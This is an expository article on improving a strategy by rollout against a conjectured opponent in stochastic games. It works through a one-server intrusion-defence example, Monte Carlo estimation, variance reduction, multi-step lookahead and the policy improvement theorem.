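# Improving a strategy by rollout against a conjectured opponent

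## Games, strategies and expected cost

Rollout improves a decision rule by simulation. A player starts with a rule that gives an action for every situation. Before each move, the player simulates each available action, assuming a return to the old rule afterwards, and takes the action with the lowest expected cost. In a game, the outcome also depends on the opponent, so the player needs a conjecture about how the opponent acts, which may be wrong.

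Network defence is a typical setting. The operator of a server can take it offline and reinstall it, which removes any intruder but interrupts users' work. Whether this is worth doing depends on how often an attacker tries to get in, which the operator can only guess. We need some terms from game theory and the theory of sequential decisions to define what makes one strategy better than another, and by how much.

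### Stochastic games

The standard model for such interactions is the stochastic game, which goes back to Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*. Solan and Vieille (2015), in a retrospective also titled *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. With two players it has these parts:

- a finite set of states $s$, each a complete description of the situation at one moment;
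- a finite set of actions $a$ for the player and another set of actions $w$ for the opponent;
- transition probabilities $f(s' \mid s, a, w)$, which give the chance that the next state is $s'$ when the two sides choose $a$ and $w$ in state $s$;
- a stage cost $c(s, a, w)$, which the player pays at that step;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, by which each later step's cost is multiplied once more.

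At every step, both sides see the state and choose their actions at the same time, the player incurs the stage cost, and the next state is drawn at random. In much of the literature, players maximise rewards instead of minimising costs. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so the same theory applies.

The discount factor keeps the total finite. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a cost of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, and a cost ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same cost today. Shapley's original model did not use discounting because, as *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* notes, it assumed that play ends with probability 1. Discounting costs by a factor of 0.9 per step gives the same expected total as an undiscounted game that has a 10% chance of stopping after every step.

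The running example is a small game with one server, which is either healthy (H) or compromised (C). The player is the defender, who either waits or restores the server. The attacker either attacks or holds off, and an attack on a healthy server succeeds unless the defender restores the server in the same step. Let the attack rate $p$ be the probability that the attacker attacks at any given step. The rules are as follows, with $\gamma = 0.9$.

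| State | Defender's action | Cost at this step | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | wait | 0 | C with probability $p$, otherwise H |
| H | restore | 1 | H |
| C | wait | 3 | C |
| C | restore | 1 | H |

The defender starts with a base strategy of never restoring, a poor strategy chosen to leave room for improvement. It conjectures that the attacker's rate is $p = 0.2$, but the real attacker may have a different rate.

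The one-server example is a simplified version of a game that *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses to study intrusions into a company network. In the original game, the state is the number of compromised servers, from 0 to $N$. An attack has some probability of adding one to that number, and recovery resets it to zero. The cost of leaving the intruder alone rises with the number of compromised servers. The defender cannot see the state and has only the alerts from an intrusion detection system. In the one-server example, the defender sees immediately whether the server is compromised.

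### Best responses and equilibrium

A strategy, usually called a policy in the technical literature, is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each situation. We write $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the player takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\sigma(w \mid s)$ for the probability that the opponent takes action $w$ in that state. Strategies of this form, which depend only on the current state and not on how play reached it, are called stationary.

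Stationary strategies ignore the past, which limits what players can achieve. Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*, illustrate this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. If the players may use only stationary strategies, the only stable outcome is for both to defect every time. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, requires remembering only that move. Two tit-for-tat players always cooperate, and neither gains by deviating if both care enough about the future.

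The quantity to compare is the expected total cost, discounted, from a starting state $s$:

$$J^{\pi,\sigma}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,c(s,a_0,w_0) + \gamma\, c(s_1,a_1,w_1) + \gamma^2 c(s_2,a_2,w_2) + \cdots\,\right].$$

Both strategies appear in the superscript because both affect the cost. If the opponent actually plays $\sigma$ and the player conjectures that it plays $\hat\sigma$, then $J^{\pi,\hat\sigma}$ is the conjectured cost of $\pi$ and $J^{\pi,\sigma}$ is its actual cost. The player can calculate the conjectured cost but incurs the actual cost.

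A best response to $\sigma$ is a strategy with the lowest possible expected cost against $\sigma$. There may be several. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. Shapley proved that an equilibrium in stationary strategies exists when the game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's loss is the other's gain. In 1964, Fink extended the result to discounted games in which the two sides' interests may partly coincide. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) restates Fink's theorem for finitely many players, states and actions.

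The defender could play its half of an equilibrium instead of relying on a conjecture about the attacker. In a zero-sum game, this limits the damage whatever the attacker does. But Hammar and colleagues describe computing an equilibrium as generally intractable for their network game. An equilibrium strategy is also cautious, so a defender using it will restore too often against an attacker who seldom attacks.

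### A fixed opponent leaves a one-player problem

Suppose the opponent's strategy $\sigma$ stays the same throughout and depends only on the current state. The player still does not know what the opponent will do at a given step, but it knows the probabilities, and these are the same every time the game returns to that state. From the player's side the opponent is then one more source of chance, on a par with a die. Averaging over the opponent's actions gives a new cost and new transition probabilities that mention only the state and the player's own action:

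$$c_\sigma(s,a) = \sum_{w} \sigma(w \mid s)\, c(s,a,w),$$

$$f_\sigma(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{w} \sigma(w \mid s)\, f(s' \mid s,a,w).$$

The result is a Markov decision process, which has states, actions, transition probabilities, costs and a discount factor, but only one decision-maker. Zhu and Lin prove that the new transition probabilities are valid, summing to 1 for every state and action, and that a best response in the game is the same as an optimal strategy in this process. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, states the reduction for any number of opponents and classes it as exact. The attacker's aims, such as money or destruction, affect the problem only through $\sigma$.

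The table for the server already includes this averaging step. If the defender waits in H, the server moves to C if the attacker attacks and stays in H otherwise. Weighting these outcomes by $p$ and $1-p$ gives the first row. If the defender restores, the server ends up in H whatever the attacker does, so the averaging changes nothing.

Markov decision processes have a well-developed theory, which Richard Bellman set out in the 1950s and on which rollout draws. Its main tool is an equation that splits a total cost into the cost now and the cost from the next state onwards. For a given strategy $\pi$ the Bellman equation is

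$$J^{\pi,\sigma}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[c_\sigma(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} f_\sigma(s' \mid s,a)\, J^{\pi,\sigma}(s')\right].$$

There is one such equation per state and one unknown per state, and all the equations are linear. For the defender who never restores, with $p = 0.2$, they read

$$J(H) = 0 + 0.9\,[\,0.8\,J(H) + 0.2\,J(C)\,], \qquad J(C) = 3 + 0.9\,J(C).$$

The equation for the best response replaces the average over the player's actions with a minimum:

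$$J^{*}(s) = \min_a \left[c_\sigma(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} f_\sigma(s' \mid s,a)\, J^{*}(s')\right].$$

Because of the minimum, this second system is not linear, but it still has exactly one solution. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (Hammar, 2024) gives the standard reason, which is that applying the right-hand side to any two guesses at $J^*$ shrinks the largest gap between them by at least the factor $\gamma$. Repeating this operation, a procedure known as value iteration, therefore makes every starting guess converge to the same solution. A player who then takes a minimising action in each state is playing a best response. This strategy needs neither memory nor randomness, since an average over several actions can never be lower than the smallest value among them. Rollout combines the two equations by taking the minimum for the current move and using the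 base strategy's cost $J^{\pi,\hat\sigma}$ for everything after it.

Garrido-Merchán works through a small zero-sum game that shows how far such a figure depends on the opponent. The game alternates between two states whatever the players do, with $\gamma = 0.9$, and the numbers are rewards, so higher is better for the first player. With both strategies fixed, the first player's expected reward is −0.3 in one state and 1.75 in the other. Solving the two linear equations gives a total of 6.71 from the first state. Against an opponent who plays a best response, the first player can secure at most 4.74. The first player gets the extra 1.97 only because this opponent plays badly. Similarly, a low conjectured cost can mean that the strategy is good or that the conjectured opponent is too weak.

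The condition on $\sigma$ can be loosened to let the opponent also react to the last $K$ steps of play. Zhu and Lin show that the reduction still works if the state includes a record of those steps, and that the player needs to remember no more steps than the opponent does. However, this increases the number of states. In the server game, each step has eight possible records (two states, two actions for each side), so an attacker who remembers three steps increases the number of states from 2 to as many as $8^3 \times 2 = 1{,}024$.

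The problem is harder when the opponent picks one of several strategies at random before play begins and the player does not know which. Every past move, however long ago it happened, is then evidence about the choice. Zhu and Lin prove that the best response may need more than any fixed length of memory and is computationally hard to find. If the opponent changes its strategy as it learns, $c_\sigma$ and $f_\sigma$ also change. Garrido-Merchán points out that the condition is violated whenever both sides learn at once, so the usual convergence guarantees for one-player learning do not apply.

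### When the player cannot see the state

Real defenders rarely know whether a server is compromised. They see alerts, some of them false. The usual remedy is to replace the unknown state with a belief $b$, which assigns a probability to each possible state given everything the player has observed and done. After taking action $a$ and receiving observation $y$, the player revises the belief by Bayes' rule:

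$$b'(s') \;\propto\; z(y \mid s') \sum_{s}\sum_{w} b(s)\,\sigma(w \mid s)\, f(s' \mid s,a,w),$$

where $z(y \mid s')$ is the probability of that observation in state $s'$, and the sign $\propto$ means that the player rescales the results to sum to 1. The double sum predicts where the game has moved; the factor in front corrects the prediction in the light of the observation. With a fixed opponent of the kind described above, the belief contains everything in the player's history that bears on the future. It can therefore take the place of the state in the Bellman equations, although there are now infinitely many possible beliefs. Hammar notes what this does to the difficulty: the effort of solving an ordinary Markov decision process grows only polynomially with its size, whereas the version with hidden states is PSPACE-hard, which puts it among problems for which nobody knows an efficient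 general method.

The update depends on the opponent's strategy $\sigma$. A single decision-maker could estimate the current state using only a model of the system and its sensors, but a player in a game also needs a model of the opponent. Suppose, in an invented example, that the defender knows the server was healthy a moment ago, has waited one step, and now receives an alert. Alerts occur with probability 0.8 when the server is compromised and 0.1 when it is healthy. A defender who conjectures $p = 0.2$ concludes that the server is compromised with probability 0.67, while one who conjectures $p = 0.05$ gets 0.30 from the same alert. A wrong conjecture thus distorts the defender's estimate of the current state as well as its forecast.

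If both sides have private information, the player also needs a belief about what the opponent believes, because the opponent's next move depends on it. The opponent likewise needs a belief about the player's belief, and so on without end. Hammar and colleagues avoid this regress by assuming that the attacker sees everything, including the defender's alerts, and so can calculate the defender's belief exactly. They justify the assumption partly as a worst case and partly by the example of insider attacks. Li, Hammar and colleagues (2024), in *Conjectural Online Learning with First-order Beliefs in Asymmetric Information Stochastic Games*, drop the assumption and stop the regress at the first level. Each player keeps a belief only about the state, and predicts the opponent's moves as if the opponent held the same belief. This makes the calculation manageable but introduces an error, because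 the opponent has seen different things and will usually believe something else. Even a player whose candidate strategies include the opponent's true one may then settle on another that fits the observations better.

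## Estimating what each action will cost

Rollout needs one number for each action open to the player: the expected total cost of taking that action now and following the base strategy from the next step onwards. This number is the action value, usually written $Q$. With a base strategy $\pi$ and a conjecture $\hat\sigma$ about the opponent, it is

$$Q^{\pi,\hat\sigma}(s,a) = c_{\hat\sigma}(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} f_{\hat\sigma}(s' \mid s,a)\, J^{\pi,\hat\sigma}(s').$$

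The first term is the cost of the current step, averaged over what the conjectured opponent might do. The second is the discounted cost of the base strategy from wherever the game goes next. The rollout strategy $\tilde\pi$ takes an action with the lowest value:

$$\tilde\pi(s) \in \arg\min_a Q^{\pi,\hat\sigma}(s,a).$$

The player repeats the calculation at its next move, so it never goes back to the base strategy. It assumes that it will only in order to estimate future costs.

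### The procedure

In a small game the player can solve the Bellman equations for $J^{\pi,\hat\sigma}$ and put the answer into the formula. In a large one it estimates $Q$ by simulation. Bertsekas (2019), in *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the standard procedure for a single decision-maker. Against a conjectured opponent it runs as follows:

1. Copy the current state into a simulator and pick one of the available actions.
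2. Draw the opponent's action from the conjecture, note the cost of the step, and draw the next state.
3. Play on, drawing the player's actions from the base strategy and the opponent's from the conjecture. Discount each cost and add it to the total.
4. Repeat from the same starting point many times and average the totals.
5. Do the same for every other action, then take the one with the lowest average in the real game.

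A player who cannot see the state draws a starting state from its belief for each run.

The server game is small enough to solve exactly. Under the conjectured attack rate of 0.2, the base strategy of never restoring costs 30 from the compromised state C and 19.29 from the healthy state H. The base strategy always waits, so these are also the costs of waiting. Restoring costs 1 and leads to H from either state, for a total cost of $1 + 0.9 \times 19.29 = 18.36$. This is lower than the cost of waiting in either state, so the defender restores in both.

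Restoring a healthy server is wasteful. It has the lower estimated cost only because the base strategy never restores, so the calculation treats a compromised server as compromised forever. Restoring costs 1 and delays the compromise by one step, which saves 1.93. A longer lookahead corrects the mistake.

### Backgammon

Backgammon was the first large-scale test of the method. A position's natural value is the expected number of points won, but the dice produce too many continuations to enumerate. In *Learning and Improving Backgammon Strategy*, Galperin (1994) had a parallel computer play many games to the end after each legal move, with a learned evaluation function choosing the moves for both sides. The computer then played the move that led to the most wins. This player beat the original 75% of the time. Galperin thought that a proof of improvement would be "formidable".

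Two years later, Tesauro and Galperin (1996), in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, recognised the method as a single step of policy iteration, an older procedure already known to improve a strategy. Their formula is the one above with rewards in place of costs. Galperin used the name "rollout" in 1994, and the 1996 paper presents it as an existing backgammon term for playing a position out many times with different dice, although Bertsekas credits Tesauro with coining it.

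Tesauro and Galperin used one fixed strategy for both sides, so they conjectured that the opponent plays exactly like the base player. They then tested the program against TD-Gammon, a much stronger neural-network player, set to its most basic level. Their simplest network lost by an average of 0.52 points per game without rollouts and 0.01 with them. A somewhat better network went from losing by 0.32 to winning by 0.04. Rollouts therefore helped even though the conjecture was plainly wrong about the opponent's skill. This kind of error probably matters little in backgammon, since a sound move against one competent player tends to be sound against another. An attacker on a computer network may behave much less like the defender's own strategy.

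The rollouts took a lot of computing time because a typical position offers about 20 legal moves, and the best candidates often differ by only about 0.01 points. Tesauro and Galperin estimated that telling them apart takes 10,000 or more games per move. Even that estimate is low. Every game is won or lost by at least one point, so for evenly matched sides the average of 10,000 games still has a standard error of at least 0.01, as large as the difference itself. They avoided most of the work by dropping moves during the simulation when those moves were very unlikely to be the best or were too close to the leader for the choice to matter. Choosing one move still required about a million decisions by the base player.

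### Sampling error

Solving the equations exactly leaves only the errors in the game model or in the conjecture about the opponent. But it requires one equation per state, which rules it out for backgammon and most games with hidden states.

Monte Carlo simulation, as in the five steps above, avoids this. Its work grows with the number of actions and the length of the runs, not with the number of states in the game, but it produces a noisy average. In the server game, suppose the defender waits in H and the server first becomes compromised after $T$ steps. The run then costs $30 \times 0.9^T$, which is 27 if the attacker strikes at once and about 10 if the first attack comes at the tenth step. The standard deviation from run to run is 6.5, while the average costs of the two actions differ by only 0.93.

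Hoeffding's inequality gives a safe number of runs without any knowledge of the distribution beyond its range. If each run costs between 0 and 30, the average $\hat Q$ of $n$ independent runs satisfies

$$\Pr\left(|\hat Q - Q| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{2n\varepsilon^2}{30^2}\right).$$

The two averages will be in the right order if each is within 0.464, half the gap, of its true value. Allowing each average a 0.025 probability of missing that range gives 95% confidence that both are within it, and solving for $n$ gives about 9,150 runs per action. In C, where the gap is 11.6, about 60 runs per action are enough, because the number required is inversely proportional to the square of the gap.

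The figure of 9,150 is enough even for the worst distribution that fits the range, and the actual distribution needs fewer runs. Using the actual standard deviations and a normal approximation, about 240 runs per action give a 95% chance of the right order. A program can estimate the spread as it goes and stop early, as Tesauro and Galperin did with their confidence bounds.

The number of actions is a separate problem when one move consists of several decisions. A defender who chooses for each of ten servers whether to restore it has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ actions to simulate. Bertsekas proposes making the decisions one at a time, using the base strategy to fill in those not yet made. This takes 20 evaluations, and he proves that the result is still no worse than the base strategy. However, the method can fail to find an improvement when only changing two decisions at once would help.

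### Stopping early and assuming one reply

A simulated run of the server game never ends, so the defender has to cut it off. After $m$ steps, later costs are weighted by at most $\gamma^m$. Here the remaining cost is never more than 30, so stopping after 50 steps lowers an estimate by at most $0.9^{50} \times 30$, or just under 0.16. Unlike sampling error, this bias does not shrink with more runs. It does little harm here because it lowers the estimates for both actions by almost the same amount.

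To stop a simulation much sooner, the player must estimate the cost of the remaining moves. It simulates $m$ steps and adds $\gamma^m \hat J(s_m)$, where $\hat J$ is a rough estimate of the base strategy's cost from the state reached, so any error in $\hat J$ is also multiplied by $\gamma^m$. Tesauro and Galperin used this method, called truncated rollout, for networks too slow to play whole games. One small network lost 0.0152 points per move on 800 test positions. With runs of 11 steps, each ending in the network's own evaluation, the loss fell to 0.0032. They estimated that the world's best human players would lose 0.005 to 0.006 on the same test. Short runs were faster because they involve fewer moves and because the result of a few dice rolls and an evaluation varies less than a final score.

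An evaluation function may predict totals well but estimate the much smaller differences between actions poorly. In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, Moghaddasi (2026) trained four such functions for a team of simulated firefighting crews. They predicted the team's overall result with an $R^2$ of about 0.9, but their estimates of individual actions' effects were 9 to 42 times larger than the effects he measured by restoring the simulator and trying each action.

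Long runs have a drawback if the simulator is imperfect, because small errors accumulate and the simulated trajectories drift away from the real ones. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) show this for a learned model in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, and they stop each run once its estimated error passes a limit. A wrong conjecture about the opponent would probably cause the same drift, since every simulated step adds another move that the real opponent might not make.

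A more drastic way to reduce computation is to replace the opponent's random action with a single nominal one, such as the most likely. One run per action is then enough if nothing else in the game is random. In chess, the nominal reply can be the move a strong engine predicts. Control engineers call this approach certainty equivalence. It ignores the effects of less likely replies. At an attack rate of 0.2, the most likely action is always to hold off, so a defender who assumes it computes a cost of 0 for waiting in H and 1 for restoring. The defender would compute the same costs at a rate of 0.49.

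Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, recommends a compromise of averaging properly over the first step and using nominal values only for later steps, because the first step determines the action while the later ones only supply the estimate of future cost used in that choice. The server game supports this. If the attacker strikes with probability 0.2 now and never again, waiting in H costs $0.9 \times 0.2 \times 30 = 5.4$ and restoring costs 1. Both estimates are far too low, but they rank the two actions in the same order as the exact calculation.

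| Method, healthy server | Value of waiting | Value of restoring | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | 19.29 | 18.36 | restore |
| Monte Carlo, 240 runs per action (± one standard error) | 19.29 ± 0.42 | 18.36 ± 0.38 | restore, with 95% probability |
| Exact average over runs cut off at 50 steps | 19.13 | 18.20 | restore |
| Attacker always holds off | 0 | 1 | wait |
| Random first step, then attacker holds off | 5.40 | 1 | restore |

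### Giving every action the same luck

The player needs only the difference between two action values, and it can estimate this much more accurately than either value alone. If $A$ and $B$ are the simulated costs of two actions, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(A - B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, B).$$

Independent runs have zero covariance. If the player instead uses the same random draws for both actions, a run in which the opponent is unusually aggressive raises both estimates, and much of the noise cancels when the estimates are compared. This technique is called common random numbers. *DC-Ada* (2026), which applies it to teams of robots, notes that it helps whenever the covariance is positive, which is typically the case when the two simulated trajectories stay similar.

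Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, quantifies the gain from sharing the environment's random draws between two runs of the same strategy. Sharing the draws removes all the variance they cause in the difference between the runs. If the draws account for a fraction $\lambda$ of the total variance, independent runs need $1/(1-\lambda)$ times as many repetitions for the same accuracy.

In the server game, we can simulate waiting and restoring in pairs of runs, with the attacker making the same choices at the same times in both. Four times out of five there is no attack in the first step, so the two runs continue identically and restoring has wasted exactly 1. In the remaining fifth of cases, restoring blocks an attack and saves 8.6 on average. Pairing reduces the variance of the difference from 76.5 to 21.7, so about 70 pairs give the same precision as 240 without it. A handful of runs can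 still mislead, because waiting does better in 80% of the pairs even though restoring has the lower average cost.

The result depends on how the player matches the draws between runs. Two actions can lead to different sequences of events, after which the tenth random number in one run no longer has the same role as the tenth in the other. Sakib therefore attaches each draw to an event, such as the second call to a particular tool. The defender can likewise attach the attacker's choices to the first, second and third steps at which the server is left unprotected. The run that begins with a restore then repeats the other run one step later. If waiting costs $X$, restoring costs $1 + 0.9X$, and the difference $0.1X - 1$ has a variance of only 0.42.

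Moghaddasi's simulator saves the state of its random number generator along with the state of the fire, so that all 20 of a crew's actions are tested against the same random events. Even with 256 replays per action, the estimates were too noisy to rank the actions. Once a different first action has changed where the fire spreads, the same random numbers apply to different situations, so they cancel less of the noise when actions are compared.

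### Looking several moves ahead

Ordinary rollout optimises only the current action and assumes the base strategy after that. This is the case $\ell = 1$ of a lookahead horizon of $\ell$, where the player optimises its next $\ell$ actions before assuming the base strategy. The player takes the first of these actions, discards the rest, and plans again at the next move. To choose the action, it starts from the base strategy's cost, $V_0 = J^{\pi,\hat\sigma}$, and applies value iteration $\ell - 1$ times to get $V_{\ell-1}$. It then replaces $J^{\pi,\hat\sigma}$ with $V_{\ell-1}$ in the formula for $Q$ and takes the action with the lowest value.

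Looking two steps ahead is enough to stop the defender from restoring healthy servers. After one value iteration, both states have the value 18.36, because the defender can restore at the second step whatever has happened. Waiting in H now costs $0.9 \times 18.36 = 16.52$, and restoring costs 17.52. In C, restoring is still the better choice. Waiting while healthy and restoring once compromised is the best response to the conjectured attacker. The defender who assumed no attacks also waited in H, but would have done so however expensive an intrusion was.

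Longer horizons quickly become impractical to compute, because every action branches into every possible outcome, and each outcome into every next action. Hammar and colleagues measured computing times that grow exponentially with $\ell$. In their network game, the defender has two actions and can observe 26,178 different alert levels, so one step of lookahead can lead to about 52,000 different beliefs, and two steps to about 2.7 billion. Each of these beliefs needs its own estimate of the base strategy's cost. For large versions of the game, they sample the outcomes instead of enumerating them.

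Long simulation takes less computation than a full search to the same depth. Tesauro and Galperin put the computation for a full search at $B^D$, where $B$ is the number of branches at each step and $D$ is the depth, and for simulation at $N \cdot B \cdot D$, where $N$ is the number of simulated games per move. The computation for simulation grows only in proportion to the depth because the base strategy makes all the later decisions without searching for better ones. Bertsekas likewise treats truncated rollout as a less computationally demanding substitute for some of the lookahead. He warns against saving computation on the first step, where discarding candidate actions too early can seriously damage the resulting strategy.

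"Optimising the next $\ell$ actions" can mean fixing a list of actions in advance or planning each later action as a function of what the player will have observed by then. If nothing is random, the two are equivalent, since the player can foresee every state. Otherwise a fixed list can never do better and often does worse. With three steps of lookahead from H, the defender's best list is to wait, wait and restore, at a cost of 15.41. If the defender can check the server before the second action, it restores the server then if it is compromised and waits if it is not, which lowers the cost to 15.05. Restoring at once costs 15.87 either way. Both methods choose to wait first, but using a fixed list reduces the advantage of waiting from 0.82 to 0.46, and in a closer case it could change the choice of first action.

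Read literally, the formula in Li and colleagues minimises over fixed lists of actions $a_t, a_{t+1}, \ldots, a_{t+\ell-1}$, given only the current belief. Hammar and colleagues give the same kind of formula, but they explain a horizon above one as $\ell - 1$ value iterations, and value iteration takes a new minimum at every belief the player might reach. Their method as described therefore lets later actions depend on later alerts, although the formula does not show this. Bertsekas (2021), in *Rollout for Deterministic and Stochastic Problems*, avoids the ambiguity by minimising over the current action and a complete strategy for each later step.

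## Why one step of lookahead improves the strategy

Each action value accounts for only one deviation from the base strategy, but the rollout strategy may deviate at every move. Although each deviation looks good on its own, we still need to prove that the rollout strategy performs at least as well as the base strategy. The proof takes only a few lines when the opponent's strategy is fixed, although Galperin expected it to be formidable.

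### The theorem and its proof

Take any base strategy $\pi$, a fixed conjecture $\hat\sigma$ and the resulting rollout strategy $\tilde\pi$. According to the policy improvement theorem,

$$J^{\tilde\pi,\hat\sigma}(s) \le J^{\pi,\hat\sigma}(s) \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

Both sides are conjectured costs. The conjecture stays the same throughout the proof, so we leave it out of the superscripts.

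The proof starts with a single move. The base strategy's cost from $s$ is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the base strategy takes each action. The smallest value cannot exceed that average:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,\tilde\pi(s)) = \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) \;\le\; \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^{\pi}(s,a) = J^{\pi}(s).$$

Writing out the action value on the left gives

$$J^{\pi}(s) \;\ge\; c_{\hat\sigma}(s,\tilde\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} f_{\hat\sigma}(s' \mid s,\tilde\pi(s))\, J^{\pi}(s').$$

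The right-hand side is the cost of deviating once and then returning to the base strategy. It contains $J^{\pi}(s')$, and the same inequality holds at $s'$. Substituting it there gives the cost of deviating twice, which is no higher. After $k$ substitutions,

$$J^{\pi}(s) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} \gamma^t c_{\hat\sigma}(s_t,\tilde\pi(s_t)) + \gamma^k J^{\pi}(s_k) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right].$$

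As $k$ grows, the last term goes to zero because $J^{\pi}$ is bounded and $\gamma^k$ goes to zero. The remaining sum is the full cost of the rollout strategy, which completes the proof.

The server game illustrates the substitutions. From the healthy state H, never restoring costs 19.29, restoring once and then giving up costs 18.36, and restoring twice costs 17.52. The cost falls to 13.24 with ten restores and 10.05 with fifty, and its limit is 10. The player who computed 18.36 before its first move therefore overestimated the cost of its own strategy. When the evaluation is exact, the lowest action value is always an upper limit on the rollout strategy's cost against the conjectured opponent.

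For games of fixed length, Bertsekas proves the same result by backward induction, without discounting. After the last move, both strategies face the same final cost. At move $k$, the rollout strategy takes the action with the lowest total cost, assuming the base strategy is used afterwards. If rollout is no worse than the base strategy from move $k+1$ onwards, it is therefore no worse from move $k$ onwards.

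If the base and rollout strategies have the same cost in every state, the base strategy is already a best response to the conjecture. All the inequalities above then become equalities, so $J^{\pi}$ solves the equation for the best response, which has exactly one solution. If the player cannot see the state, the same argument applies with beliefs in place of states.

### What the proof needs

The improvement is guaranteed only if the opponent plays the same way whichever strategy the player uses. Suppose a guard protects one of two doors at each step while an intruder picks one, and the guard incurs a cost of 1 whenever the intruder finds a door unguarded. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a guard who chooses at random incurs an expected total cost of 5, whatever the intruder does. If the guard conjectures that the intruder picks the left door 60% of the time, one step of rollout leads the guard to always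 protect the left door, at a conjectured cost of 4. If the intruder notices this and always picks the right door, the cost rises to 10. *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (2026) describes the same difficulty in games with hidden states. Its improvement step assumes that the opponent's past strategy is fixed, but a simultaneous change by the opponent can alter both the player's belief and the future costs that the step relied on.

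The opponent's action probabilities must also depend only on the state. If an attacker tries with probability 0.2 at the first step and never again, a defender who never restores has an expected cost of 5.40 starting from H. A defender who assumes that the probability is 0.2 at every step will restore every time, for a total cost of 10. Adding the step number to the state solves this particular problem, because the attacker's action probabilities then depend only on the enlarged state.

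The proof also requires $J^{\pi}$ to be the exact cost of one real strategy. Otherwise the average in its first line need not equal $J^{\pi}(s)$, and the player may pursue a low cost that no strategy can achieve. *Newton's method for reinforcement learning and model predictive control* (Bertsekas, 2022) gives a weaker sufficient condition. Let $TJ$ be the result of applying one value iteration to an estimate $J$. If $TJ \le J$ in every state, the strategy that minimises against $J$ costs no more than $J$. The cost of a real strategy always meets this condition. Taking the lower of two strategies' costs in each state also meets it, so a player can use several base strategies at once. The average of the strategies' costs may not meet it.

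The player must include the base strategy's action among the candidates. Take a defender whose base strategy is to restore only when the server is compromised, at a cost of 1.53 from H. If the defender's software drops "wait" from the list of actions for a healthy server, the defender will always restore, at a cost of 10. The guarantee also holds when a player makes the parts of a large decision one at a time, as Bertsekas proposes, because the options for each part always include the base strategy's choice.

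The inequality for a single move must hold in every state that the new strategy reaches, but it need not hold elsewhere. A player who runs out of time and falls back on the base action loses some of the gain but keeps the guarantee, because the inequality then holds with equality. Choosing any action other than the minimiser or the base action can break the guarantee. With the base strategy just described, the cost of waiting in H is 1.53 only because the defender will restore the server once it is compromised. If the defender then fails to restore it, the cost is 19.29.

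### From never restoring to the best response

The server game has only four deterministic strategies. The table gives the cost of each one against an attack rate of 0.2, the action values computed from it, and the strategy that rollout produces.

| Base strategy | Cost from H | Cost from C | H: wait / restore | C: wait / restore | Rollout strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never restore | 19.29 | 30 | 19.29 / 18.36 | 30 / 18.36 | always restore |
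| Restore only in H | 10 | 30 | 12.60 / 10 | 30 / 10 | always restore |
| Always restore | 10 | 10 | 9 / 10 | 12 / 10 | restore only in C |
| Restore only in C | 1.53 | 2.37 | 1.53 / 2.37 | 5.14 / 2.37 | no change |

One step of rollout changes the defender's strategy from never restoring to always restoring, which cuts the cost from 19.29 to 10 in H and from 30 to 10 in C. A second step, with always restoring as the base strategy, gives the best response, which is to restore only in C. A third step changes nothing. Repeating rollout in this way is called policy iteration. When the conjecture is fixed, each step lowers the cost in at least one state and raises it in none until the defender reaches a best response. No strategy can therefore recur, and since there are finitely many, the process must stop.

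The first step goes too far because it overestimates the cost of a successful attack. Restoring a healthy server costs 1. It prevents an attack with probability 0.2, and the benefit comes one step later, so it saves $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$ times the difference in cost between a compromised and a healthy server. Restoring is therefore worthwhile only if that difference exceeds $1/0.18 = 5.56$. Under the base strategy, the difference is 10.71 because that strategy never repairs the damage. But the rollout strategy repairs it at the next step, so the difference is zero for a defender who follows the rollout strategy.

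A second step of policy iteration corrects the mistake by evaluating the defender's new behavior. Looking two moves ahead leads to the same strategy.

Overreactions like this probably occur wherever the base strategy handles some situation very badly. The rollout strategy will then try too hard to avoid that situation, even though it could now handle it well. The theorem allows this because it compares the new strategy only with the old one and does not limit how far either is from the best response.

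### How large the improvement must be

The distance to the best response has its own bound. Let $J^*$ be the best response's cost and let $\|\cdot\|$ denote the largest absolute difference over all states. With exact evaluation and a lookahead horizon of $\ell$,

$$\|J^{\tilde\pi} - J^*\| \;\le\; \gamma^{\ell}\, \|J^{\pi} - J^*\|.$$

Value iteration never raises the estimate when it starts from the cost $J^{\pi}$ of a real strategy, so the estimate $J$ after $\ell - 1$ iterations still satisfies $TJ \le J$. The rollout strategy therefore costs no more than $T^{\ell}J^{\pi}$. Each iteration also multiplies the estimate's distance from $J^*$ by at most $\gamma$, so after $\ell$ iterations the distance is at most $\gamma^{\ell}$ times the original.

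*Beyond the One Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves both the improvement and this rate for any horizon. However, replacing $\gamma$ with $\gamma^{\ell}$ is not valid in every known result about policy iteration. For example, the paper's bound on the number of steps to reach the optimum still contains the term $1/(1-\gamma)$, which a longer horizon does not reduce.

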